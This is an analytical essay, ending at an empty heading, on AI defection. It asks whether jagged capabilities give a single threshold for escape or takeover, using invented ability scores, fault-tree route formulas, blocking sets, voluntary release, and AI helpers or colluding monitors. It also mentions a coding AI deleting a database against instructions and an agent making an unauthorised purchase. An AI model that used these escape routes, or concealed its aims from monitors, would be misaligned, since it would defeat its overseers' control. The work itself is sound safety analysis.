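# Uneven AI capabilities and the question of a single threshold for successful defection

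## The idea of an AI that cooperates until it can defect

In writing on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), defection means that an AI system deliberately acts against the people who oversee it, in pursuit of aims they did not give it. For instance, a system might copy itself to computers its developer does not control, or quietly sabotage work its developer relies on. An old worry in the field is that a system with the wrong aims would cooperate while it was too weak to get away with defecting, and its overseers would discover those aims only when they could no longer do much about them.

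Getting away with defection probably takes several abilities, and AI systems acquire abilities unevenly, so a model can outdo specialists at one task and fail at another that most people find easy. The moment when an AI "becomes able to defect" may therefore not be a single point, though people who discuss the worry tend to speak as if it were. Anyone judging whether a given system could defect needs to know whether to watch for one threshold or several.

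### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tells the best-known version of the worry as a story in *Superintelligence* (2014). Self-driving vehicles and military drones come into wide use and occasionally kill someone by mistake. Investigators trace the accidents to errors of judgement, which smarter systems make less often. People conclude, with plenty of data to support them, that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a machine with general intelligence and tests it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world. Its behaviour improves as its intelligence rises, so the researchers let it out, but the pattern no longer holds. In Bostrom's words, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He calls this switch the treacherous turn: the AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and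 starts to remake the world according to its own values.

Suppose an AI system has aims its developers would reject. While it is weak, they can switch it off or retrain it, and they will if its behaviour reveals those aims. A system that understands its situation can therefore serve its aims by behaving well. But a system with good aims also behaves well, so an overseer learns little from good behaviour about which kind of system it is.

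Probability makes "little" more exact. After a clean test, the odds that the system's aims are good equal the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio:

P(good behaviour, given good aims) ÷ P(good behaviour, given bad aims)

If a system with bad aims always plays along, it is as certain to pass each test as a system with good aims. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, and even a thousand clean tests don't change the overseer's odds that the system has good aims. But if a system with bad aims slips up in, for example, 1% of tests, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing 300 of them is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. In that case, 300 clean tests multiply the odds of good aims by about 20. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on an ability to conceal bad aims, which a weak system may not yet have.

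In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's argument with one from the philosophy of religion. Some critics of theism hold that apparently pointless suffering counts against the existence of God. Sceptical theists answer that human beings know too little to tell whether any suffering really is pointless. On Danaher's reading, Bostrom similarly argues that seeming benign in testing doesn't show that an AI is benign, which makes it hard to say what test result could ever reassure anyone. Danaher thinks this either reduces Bostrom's position to absurdity or gives people one more reason to share his alarm. The difficulty is real if a system can hide its aims perfectly from the start, but much milder if systems have to learn to hide them, because tests made before they have learned still provide some evidence.

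In 2016, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel went further, arguing that for a system with limited resources, learning to have human values is much easier than learning to fake them, because a web of lies quickly gets complicated. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, reproduces his remark in its entry *Treacherous Turn*. Others call his alternative a "sordid stumble", in which a badly intentioned system gives itself away while it is still clumsy. *Treacherous Turn* replies that many tasks reward a system for being more capable in general, while few reward it for having exactly the goals a human has. This is a fair point about which goals training is likely to produce, but it does less to answer Goertzel's other point, that pretence is hard to keep up.

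Some treacherous turns would involve no pretence beforehand. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving useful answers, being pleasant and earning money, and it does all three sincerely. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. No earlier test could have exposed a hidden plan, because there was none. The timing of such a turn therefore depends on when the AI thinks of the new method, as well as on how strong it is. Bostrom also considers an AI that does not mind being terminated, because it expects the same programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in some reassuring way so that the engineers trust the next system more.

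### How strong is strong enough?

Bostrom ties the turn to a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*). An AI with such an advantage can act openly, because any attempt to stop it will fail. An AI without one may hide its plans until it gains one. This threshold is very high, and it changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Sotala adds a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, which is enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe.

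Not all short definitions use Bostrom's threshold. The Alignment Forum entry gives two reasons why an AI might cooperate early and stop later, each with its own threshold. One is that a sufficiently capable AI can take what it wants by force, so it has less to gain from trading with people. The other is that a sufficiently capable AI can resist its operators' attempts to shut it down or change its goals, so it no longer needs to look friendly. The entry does not address whether the two thresholds coincide.

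An AI's ability to survive attempts to shut it down need not develop alongside its ability to take what it wants. A system running on computers that nobody trying to stop it can find might be safe from shutdown but have no money, no allies and no authority over anyone. It could stop pretending to share its developers' goals and still depend on dealing with people for everything it needs. A system that a company has put in charge of a power grid could do enormous damage in an afternoon, or threaten to, while an engineer nearby could still turn it off. Overseers would run different tests for these two dangers.

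In *Treacherous Turn*, on the discussion site LessWrong, the AI turns once it has enough power to pursue its true objective "without risk", a stricter condition than either of the other two wordings. Read literally, hardly any agent ever meets it. Sotala also gives a reason why an AI might not wait that long. If a rival system could strike first, waiting is risky too, and even slim odds now may be better than worse odds next year. The phrase "strong enough" conflates what a system can do with the chance of success it would accept.

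### Jagged capabilities

Real AI systems improve unevenly, though the discussion so far has treated capability as a single quantity that goes up. The usual word for this unevenness, "jagged", comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a study of 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some had access to GPT-4, then the most capable model available, and some had no AI. On 18 tasks of the kind GPT-4 could handle, the consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results that graders rated more than 40% better. On another task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without.

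The researchers described a "jagged technological frontier", in which two tasks can look about equally difficult to a person, yet the AI can do one easily and can't do the other. The experiment measured people working with an AI, so it is only indirect evidence about the AI alone, and one hand-picked task cannot show how common such gaps are. GPT-4 is also long out of date, though the term "jagged" is still used. The study did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), and by then it was largely of historical interest.

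For questions about defection, an AI's capability profile is jagged if its abilities are far above human level in some areas and below it in others. People's abilities are uneven too, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the human pattern as its baseline and counts a model with the same peaks and valleys as smooth. The paper also proposes an index that reduces the unevenness to one number. The human baseline suits the paper's purpose, but it is a less exact guide to defection, because a system has to beat the particular monitoring and security around it, whether or not an average person could.

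AI capabilities have remained uneven as models have improved. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultant study, tried out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes giving it a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys. The model worked out how to control the device from the code of two existing apps and wrote six games for it on the first attempt, though Mollick could find no public instructions for this kind of use. He calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He says "almost" because the model still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. He adds that these gaps are harder to describe than they used to be because they are no longer simple errors.

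OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from the same month, seems to have different gaps. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He also notes that the leading models tie at 62 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's composite index when Fable 5.2 is not run at its most expensive setting. These are two reviewers' impressions, and neither was testing for anything like defection, but they suggest that models with the same overall score can have very different weaknesses.

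Some people expect the gaps between AI capabilities to close once AI systems can do AI research and repair their own weaknesses. Helen Toner gives reasons for doubt in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, so AI has improved faster at mathematics and programming than at work like business strategy, where nobody knows for years whether a decision was right. Settings where an opponent is trying to make the system fail are also harder than cooperative ones. Toner grants that AI may end up better than people at most or all things, but she advises paying attention to the order in which capabilities arrive and the time between them. That advice seems right for defection whether or not the gaps eventually close.

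### Two claims about a single threshold

The phrase "a single threshold" can mean two things. It can mean that a given system, as it improves, passes one point at which it becomes able to defect. It can also mean that this point falls at the same level of general capability for every system. Each system could have one such point even if the level differed between systems.

The second claim would be much more useful to an overseer. If it were true, she would only have to measure a new model's general capability and compare the result with a known danger level. If only the first were true, each system would have a point somewhere on its own path, and she would have to find it afresh for every model. Even the first claim depends on her having settled what counts as success, since surviving shutdown and taking things by force may become possible at different times. It also depends on the defences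 staying the same, because better monitoring raises the level of concealment a system needs and could leave a system that was able to defect unable to do so.

A made-up example helps distinguish the two claims. Suppose defection requires four abilities, and one system, as it improves, reaches the required level in each at the following times.

| Ability | Meaning | Time at which it reaches the required level |
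|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | Copying itself to computers its overseers do not control | 2 |
| Concealment | Keeping its aims and actions from its overseers' notice | 9 |
| Persuasion | Getting people to do what they would otherwise refuse to do | 4 |
| Resource acquisition | Getting money, computing power and other means of action | 6 |

The numbers and the order are invented, and a unit of time could be a month or a generation of models. If the system needs all four abilities at once, it becomes able to defect at time 9, when it gains concealment, and the first claim holds.

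To test the second claim, we can compare the same system at time 7 with a second system. Suppose each ability is scored from 0 to 10 and defection requires at least 5 on all four. The first system might score 9 for exfiltration, 4 for concealment, 8 for persuasion and 7 for resource acquisition. Its average is 7, but it cannot defect yet because its concealment score is too low. The second system scores 6 on everything, so it can defect with an average of only 6. Each system has a single point at which it becomes able to defect, but no average score marks that point for both. An alarm set at 7 would miss the second system, and one set at 6 would go off too early for the first. The second claim would be nearly true only if the four abilities rose more or less together in every system, so that such pairs were rare.

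## Fixing what counts as successful defection

In the made-up example above, a system needed a score of at least 5 on four abilities before it could defect, but the example didn't specify what the system would achieve by defecting. A system would surely need higher scores to take over a government than to keep one stray copy of itself running. We therefore can't say whether a system is able to defect until we decide what counts as success.

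Before judging whether a system can defect, we have to specify four things: the outcome that would count as success, the opposition (the people, software and other AI systems that would try to prevent it), the environment the system acts in, and how often it must succeed to count as able. A claim that specifies all four is either true or false, though it may be hard to test. One such claim is that a certain model, working as a coding assistant with internet access and under its developer's present monitoring, would copy itself onto outside computers and keep the copy running for a month in at least half of its attempts.

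### The outcome

Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage sets the threshold at world domination. The EA Forum entry on the term notes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because the ruler might have to withstand every existing and future attack. So an AI that wiped out most of humanity and perished in the process would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, even though the result would be a catastrophe.

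This is why Sotala uses the lower bar of a major strategic advantage. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being across the world and kill at least ten million people. An AI that acted too early might fail to take over and still kill hundreds of millions. He adds that a catastrophe of this size could weaken institutions enough for a later one to end in takeover.

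The lower bar measures harm to people, which can differ from success for the AI. Sotala notes that a defecting AI may not want to take over the world. It might only want to act more freely and protect itself from stronger AI systems. If it managed that without hurting anyone, it would have succeeded by its own standards without causing a catastrophe, whereas the AI that acted too early would have caused a catastrophe and failed. An overseer who wants to prevent disasters should define the outcome by the harm. To predict when the AI will act, she needs to know what it wants, which is a separate problem.

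Many possible outcomes also fall below ten million deaths. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to sort them by asking what people mean by "loss of control". They searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for passages explaining in some detail how an AI could cause a bad outcome. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for the researchers to estimate its cost, either by finding an existing estimate for a similar disaster or by making their own rough calculation.

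They placed the 12 on a chart with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm it has already set going. Both axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

An event that costs $550 trillion, the researchers' figure for human extinction, scores 100. They drew a lower line at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. The figure comes from a 2011 American government assessment that treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and the researchers adjusted it for inflation. The two lines give three degrees of loss of control:

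| Degree | What it covers | Scenarios out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that people can easily contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent damage, such as human extinction | 4 |

In one real case of deviation, a coding AI deleted a company's production database after its user had told it not to change anything. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, which drastically slows hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, although the AI resists. All four strict scenarios end in extinction.

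The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, more than 20 times the lower line. Stix and colleagues infer from this gap that "loss of control" doesn't properly cover deviations. But people who write about the dangers of AI have little reason to work out a scenario in which someone loses a database, so the gap may only reflect what they find worth writing about. The researchers also left out human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide what happens to them, because it was too uncertain for their method. This is a large omission for a study of defection, because an AI could dominate the world without killing everyone.

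A more basic weakness is that the chart plots the same measurement on both axes. Few of the scenarios discuss persistence in any detail, so the researchers used their estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence, which puts every point on the diagonal. They argue that the two are nearly equivalent for these 12 scenarios, which may be right, but they aren't equivalent for defection in general. A hidden copy that did nothing for ten years would fall off the diagonal because it would be very persistent but have almost no economic cost. The power-grid AI imagined earlier might also fall off it, by doing severe but brief damage.

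Stix and colleagues also warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to identify when people lose control, especially beforehand. In one of Sotala's cases, for example, an AI officially only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, and no manager wants to risk their job by going against it. There may be no day on which the AI took charge. If nobody can date the outcome, nobody can date the moment the AI became able to bring it about, however precisely they measure its abilities. An outcome such as "a copy ran for 30 days on computers outside the developer's control" is narrower, but an overseer could tell whether it had happened.

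### The opposition and the environment

How dangerous a given level of skill is depends on the circumstances. Sotala notes that the offensive capability needed to pose a major risk with biological weapons depends on how good the world's defences are. He also points out that someone with merely human intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear power's arsenal. An AI in that position would need hardly any of the abilities a fugitive AI would.

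Stix and colleagues divide a system's position into its deployment context, its affordances and its permissions. The deployment context is where people use the system and what they use it for. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is in a very different position from one that helps the same army choose targets. Affordances are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, such as internet access or the means to run code. Permissions are what its developers authorise it to do with those affordances. For example, an AI with access to a social media site might have permission to read posts there but not to publish them.

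The same model can therefore defect in one deployment but not in another. Philosophers distinguish between general and specific ability in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She still has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when she is on a court with a racquet and a ball. Similarly, an AI that could copy itself to outside computers, but is running on a machine with no connection to any, has the general ability without the specific one. A laboratory test that gives a model every tool it might need comes closer to measuring its general ability than its specific ability to defect from its current deployment.

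Permissions need more care than affordances here, because a defecting AI has no reason to respect a rule that nobody enforces. An AI has to get around a barrier if its account lacks the technical right to publish posts, but not if the developer has only told it not to publish. Stix and colleagues mention Operator, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without asking when its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases. This was probably a mistake rather than defection, but it shows why an overseer shouldn't count trained behavior among the obstacles a defecting AI would have to overcome.

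The system may also be able to improve its own position. For example, a persuasive AI might talk an employee into giving it internet access. So the overseer must specify both the affordances the system has now and how long it has to improve its position, since a system that couldn't escape within an hour might manage it within a month.

### How often it must succeed

The simplest theory of ability holds that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. But a good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt, and we don't conclude that she was unable to make it. The philosopher Romy Jaster has a theory that copes better with such cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia gives in a simplified form. A person is able to do something if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. For defection, the condition becomes:

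P(the system brings about the outcome, given that it tries, in the relevant situations) ≥ r

The "relevant situations" are those with the chosen opposition and environment, and r is the success rate that counts as ability. The theory doesn't give a number for r, so the overseer has to choose one. An overseer who leaves r unstated is testing a model for a capability without having examined what it means for a model to have one, a practice Harding and Sharadin criticize in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*

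The condition "given that it tries" raises a difficulty. Keith Lehrer imagined a man so averse to red sweets that he can't bring himself to choose one, though he would take one if he chose to. Most people would say he is unable to take a red sweet. Similarly, training might leave an AI incapable of forming the intention to defect. For safety purposes, though, it seems better to count that system as able to defect and record its unwillingness separately, because further training could remove the unwillingness and leave the skill.

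In an example from 1975, Anthony Kenny has a pack of cards whose faces he can't see. He can pick out a card that is either red or black on request, but he can't pick out a red card on request, or a black one. This is odd if being able to do something just means that it could possibly happen, because if it is possible that the card will be red or black, then it is possible that it will be red or possible that it will be black. Kenny concluded that ability is not a kind of possibility. Others have answered that it is, provided we ask whether the person succeeds across a whole set of possible situations and not just in one of them. The puzzle disappears if we define ability by a success rate. Kenny draws a red or black card every time and a red card about half the time, so if the required rate r is 90%, he is able to draw a card that is red or black but not able to draw a red one.

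A system may likewise be able to defect by one route or another without being able to defect by any particular route. Suppose that on half of all days a company's monitoring software is down, and on the other half a careless employee is on duty who approves whatever the AI asks for. The AI can't control which kind of day it is. It can get out on any day, but each route works only about half the time. If r is 90%, a tester who checked each route separately would pass the system on both tests.

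If Kenny turns the pack face up, he can draw a red card on request, and he can draw a black one, but he can't draw a single card that is both. Being able to do each of two things doesn't imply being able to do them together. An AI might be able to win over the employees it needs, and able to keep its plans secret, yet be unable to do both because every employee it approaches may report it. If it managed each in 90% of the same set of attempts, it would manage both in at least 80% of them, because the failures could cover at most 20%. If the two figures came from separate tests that each required only one of these things, there would be no such minimum, and the combined rate could be zero, as with the cards.

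Philosophers also disagree about whether a lucky success shows ability. Kenny thought it doesn't, because a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Mandelkern sets out the conflict between two natural ideas, that ability requires control and that doing something shows you were able to do it. He explains elsewhere how drawing a card makes the conflict sharp. Susie is certain to draw either a red card or a black one, so if success shows ability, she can draw a red card or she can draw a black card. But if ability requires control, she can do neither. *Does Success Entail Ability?* (Boylan 2021) takes a middle position, that past success shows you were able to succeed then, but that the general principle that success entails ability has counterexamples. Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that "able" is ambiguous, and that an accidental performance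 is enough on only one reading.

Schwarz's answer is probably the most useful one for an overseer, because it lets her choose the reading that suits the outcome. If an AI once got a copy of itself out by a fluke, she can recover the copy and ask how often it would happen again. Extinction can't be undone, even if it happens by a fluke, so r should be lower for worse outcomes. She should also say whether r applies to one attempt or to a whole period. A system that succeeds in only 1% of attempts, but gets 300 independent attempts over the period, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Most people would call it unable to succeed if r applies to one attempt, but able if r applies to the whole period.

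### One system, several verdicts

The first system in the made-up example scored 9, 4, 8 and 7 at time 7, in the order of the columns below. The table gives invented minimum scores that five outcomes might require, with the opposition and environment held fixed.

| Outcome | Exfiltration | Concealment | Persuasion | Resource acquisition | Able at time 7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy runs on outside computers for an hour | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
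| A copy keeps running there for a month | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| A copy stays hidden for a year and gathers money and helpers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | No |
| Major strategic advantage | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | No |
| Decisive strategic advantage | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | No |

On the same day, the same system can achieve the defection outcomes in two rows but not those in three others. It became able to achieve the first at time 2, when its exfiltration score reached 5, and it won't be able to achieve the third until time 9, when its concealment score reaches 5. At best, there is a single threshold for each outcome.

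The other three choices also change the verdicts. If the developer's monitoring gets worse, so that staying hidden for a year takes a concealment score of only 4, the third row becomes a yes even though the system hasn't improved. If the developer cuts the machine off from every network, the first row may become a no even though the system's exfiltration score is still 9. If the system would achieve the month-long outcome in 70 of 100 attempts, it counts as able if r is 50% but not if r is 90%.

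Arguments go wrong when "able to defect" refers to one row of the table at the start and another by the end. Someone might reason that a model is able to defect because it can get a copy of itself out, that an AI with bad aims would take over the world once it was able to defect, and that this model's aims must be good because it hasn't taken over. The first step uses the first row and the second uses the last, so the system in the table could have terrible aims and still pass. In the other direction, a developer might reason that its model can't defect because it can't take over the world, and so relaxing the monitoring would do no harm, when in fact relaxing it would turn the third row into a yes.

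The official definitions make this sort of slip easy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines loss of control in terms of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Read literally, only the first definition covers the deleted database. Stix and colleagues doubt that the code's drafters meant to include such small events, because the code treats loss of control as a risk with a significant impact on the whole European market. But a speaker who counted the database as a loss of control under the first definition, and then told the audience that loss of control has no clear way back, would be presenting an incident at one software company as a catastrophe without any new evidence.

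## Listing the routes to success and the capabilities each needs

Once an overseer has specified the outcome, the opposition, the environment and the success rate, she can ask which abilities the system would need. In the made-up example, it needed all of exfiltration, concealment, persuasion and resource acquisition. But a system might have several ways of succeeding, each of which needs only some of these abilities.

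### Routes as a formula

Suppose the outcome is that a copy of the system runs for a year outside its developer's control. The system might copy itself out, earn enough to pay for computers and stay hidden. Or it might persuade somebody to do the copying and paying, and stay hidden. Each way of succeeding, together with the abilities it needs, is a route. If E, C, P and R mean that the system has reached the required level in exfiltration, concealment, persuasion and resource acquisition, then:

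able to defect = (E and R and C) or (P and C)

Each bracket is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that its abilities are enough for one route and that the route needs all of them. All four abilities together would also be enough, but that set isn't minimal, because the system could lose persuasion and still succeed. A blocking set is a group of abilities whose absence rules out every route. Concealment is a blocking set by itself here, since both routes need it. Persuasion and exfiltration together form another, as do persuasion and resource acquisition.

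These ideas come from reliability engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how nuclear engineers draw a fault tree. They start from an event they want to avoid, such as damage to a reactor core, and work down through "and" and "or" gates to the component failures and human errors that could combine to cause it. Engineers call the smallest such combinations minimal cut sets. If the event to avoid is a successful defection, the minimal cut sets are the minimal sufficient sets above. The name is confusing here because a cut set "cuts" the overseers' control, which a blocking set protects.

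A route opens when the last of its abilities arrives, and the system becomes able to defect when the first route opens:

time of onset = the smallest, over all routes, of the latest arrival time within each route

The onset is a period of growth in which the chance of success rises from low to high, but it becomes a single moment if we treat each ability as either present or absent. In the example, exfiltration arrived at time 2, persuasion at 4, resource acquisition at 6 and concealment at 9. Concealment is the bottleneck for both routes, so both open at time 9. Even if the system became a brilliant persuader at time 1, the onset would still be at time 9.

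Suppose there is a third route that doesn't need concealment. The system copies itself to outside computers, earns enough money to cover its costs, and openly wins over enough people that nobody shuts it down.

| Route | Abilities it needs | Opens at time | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden copy | Exfiltration, resource acquisition, concealment | 9 | Concealment |
| Hidden copy with a helper | Persuasion, concealment | 9 | Concealment |
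| Open copy | Exfiltration, persuasion, resource acquisition | 6 | Resource acquisition |

The onset moves from 9 to 6, though the system has not changed. An overseer who had thought of only the first two routes would have watched concealment and felt safe for three units of time too long. Concealment alone no longer blocks every route, and neither does any other single ability. Every pair of abilities is now a blocking set except exfiltration and resource acquisition, because the second route needs neither.

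Blocking sets are useful because the overseer needs the system to lack every ability in just one set. If she can show that it lacks both concealment and resource acquisition, she knows it can't complete any route on her list, and she needn't test the other two abilities. This pair also protects her longest, until the system gains resource acquisition at time 6.

### What belongs on the list

The letters in the formula were easy to choose because the example was invented. For real systems, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control and notes that the list is not exhaustive. The last column below, which is not in the report, matches each capability to the abilities in the running example.

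| Capability | Meaning | Closest ability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Making and carrying out plans despite obstacles, including by delegating tasks and using tools | All four |
| Deception | Systematically giving others false beliefs, including about its own aims and actions | Concealment |
| Theory of mind | Inferring what people believe and want, and how they reason | Persuasion and concealment |
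| Situational awareness | Using information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is in a test | Concealment |
| Oversight evasion | Getting round monitoring or disabling it | Concealment |
| Persuasion | Convincing others to do or believe things | Persuasion |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Making or maintaining copies or variants of itself | Exfiltration and resource acquisition |

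The table lists capabilities but doesn't show which are needed together and which are alternatives. Bengio and colleagues say that experts don't agree on exactly what combination or level of capabilities a system would need. They do expect that it would have to use several together, in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. They add that it would also need a tendency to use these capabilities harmfully and a deployment that gives it the opportunity.

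Five of the seven rows bear on concealment, so what looked like one ability in the example may be several. A system that always knew when people were watching could behave well at those times and would hardly need to lie, while one that lied superbly might not need to know when it was being watched. Concealment becomes possible when the system acquires the first of these two skills if either is enough, or the second if it needs both.

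Stix and colleagues describe three disagreements that stand in the way of a better formula. The first is about which capabilities matter. They compared the 2025 edition of the same report with the European code of practice and found that both included deception, self-replication, situational awareness and the ability to do AI research. The report added others, such as scheming and offensive cyber skills, while the code added power-seeking and resistance to having one's goals changed, which are kinds of behaviour rather than capabilities. The report's list has also changed since then. Its 2026 table has no separate row for scheming or offensive cyber skills, though oversight evasion may cover much of scheming.

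Researchers also disagree about what each capability consists of, such as whether a system must be able to replicate itself to pose the dangers of autonomous replication and adaptation. And nobody knows how much of each capability is enough. In the company policies that Stix and colleagues compared in 2025, Anthropic set a threshold for AI research at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind set one at a substantial acceleration of AI progress. Neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control.

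Capabilities can also compound, which thresholds for individual capabilities usually fail to capture, as Stix and colleagues point out. At time 7, the first system in the running example scored 4 for concealment, just below the 5 it needed. But it also scored 8 for persuasion, and a system that persuasive might be able to talk round the few people who noticed what it was doing. In that case, a 4 for concealment could be enough. The formula can represent this if we write the levels into it:

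(C at least 5 and P at least 5) or (C at least 4 and P at least 8)

The formula can still handle compounding, but it gets longer because each trade-off of this kind adds another route. The harder problem is knowing how much persuasion makes up for a given weakness in concealment, and there is hardly any evidence on that.

The gates in a fault tree, which set whether all or any of its conditions must hold, can be as hard to settle as the capability levels. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for a catastrophe in which an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. The catastrophe requires all six of these conditions: such self-improvement is possible, somebody builds an AI capable of it, containment fails, people fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI doesn't make them safe itself, and nothing deters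 it. Most of these conditions concern people's actions or the AI's goals. The AI's ability to defect matters mainly for containment, which can fail because the AI escapes or because its developers never tried to contain it.

Barrett and Baum mark two gates "AND/OR?" in the part of the tree on measures for making the AI's goals safe, because they don't know which is right. Their account of containment mixes up the two. They write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if measures to contain the resulting superintelligence fail, but then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* nobody containing it. The AI needs to get past only one barrier under the first wording, but both under the second.

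### Short of superintelligence, and without an escape

Sotala thinks an AI could be a threat with only the abilities it needs to take over the world. It wouldn't be superhuman in every domain, so it might not count as a superintelligence. He therefore thinks many discussions are mistaken to assume a superintelligent AI with every ability it could need, an assumption that lets them avoid specifying which abilities matter. He calls the necessary abilities crucial capabilities and gives social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as examples, without claiming the list is complete. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he adds that they could emerge anywhere between today's narrow AI and full superintelligence.

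Sotala uses this idea against people who dismiss the danger because intelligence has many dimensions. He argues that an AI needs to be superintelligent only in the dimensions that matter. This is a good reply to someone who thinks a jagged system must be harmless. The reply is weaker if success requires all of those dimensions, because a jagged system could then be superhuman in most of them and still fail for lack of one.

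*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes two ways an AI could come to act freely without breaking out. First, people might release it on purpose. A company might do so because its competitors have, and Sotala notes that firms already let software trade enormous sums, even though a glitch cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. Other people might release an AI because they think confining it is wrong, because they believe it is safe, or because they are dying or losing a war and it is their only hope. Second, the AI might stay confined but make the decisions anyway, like a corporate adviser whom nobody dares to contradict. Sotala also mentions robots that point out hostile snipers to soldiers, who could be said to be carrying out a robot's orders once they have come to trust it.

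A voluntary release removes items from the list because each item is there to overcome an obstacle. Suppose that at time 3 a company installs the system in the running example on computers outside its developer's control and gives it a generous budget. The system no longer needs exfiltration or resource acquisition. It only has to keep running if people later want to stop it, which it can do by hiding or by winning them over, so the three routes shrink to this:

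able to defect = C or P

Persuasion arrives at time 4, so the onset moves from 6 to 4. But a release brings the onset forward only if it removes a bottleneck. Without the open route, this release wouldn't change the onset, because both other routes would still need concealment, which doesn't arrive until time 9.

What a system needs in order to be released can depend on why it is released. If developers release a system with bad aims because they trust its values, it must first have seemed trustworthy, which may require concealment. If a company releases a system to keep up with competitors, the system may only have to be useful. An overseer can't tell from the system's abilities which of these will happen, so she has to treat release as part of the environment and ask what capabilities the system would need if somebody released it.

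### Borrowed abilities

A system that lacks an ability may be able to use someone else's. Bengio and colleagues count delegating tasks and using tools among the agentic capabilities, and an AI that is bad at arithmetic can run a calculator. It might also prompt another AI or find a person willing to help. Bengio and colleagues suggest that some people may want to weaken human control out of malice or because they think AI should be freer, and that others may become attached to an AI and try to lift its restrictions. Each letter in the formula then becomes an "or" statement. For example, P, for persuasion, becomes "the system can persuade, or it has a helper who can".

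So the profile that matters may be that of a group. At time 7, the first system fell below the required 5 only in concealment, where it scored 4. Suppose a second system scores 6 for concealment and 2 for everything else. Neither system could take either of the hidden routes alone, but they could take both if they could pool their abilities completely, and testing each system separately would not reveal this.

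Pooling is rarely that complete, though. Finding a helper and getting it to cooperate takes abilities too, and each new helper might report the plan. Some abilities are also harder for a helper to supply. A helper can write a program or pay a bill for the system, but it can't easily make the system's own behaviour look innocent to the people reading it. The exception is a helper that monitors the system, as developers increasingly use one AI to monitor another. A monitor that didn't report what it saw would make up for the system's inability to hide its behaviour.

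Other AIs can also help the overseer. Barrett and Baum include the possibility that some AIs stop others from gaining a decisive advantage. A defector in a world with many capable systems therefore has more potential helpers and opponents, and which effect is larger depends on whether those systems would rather help the defector or report it.

### Multiplying stages and counting routes

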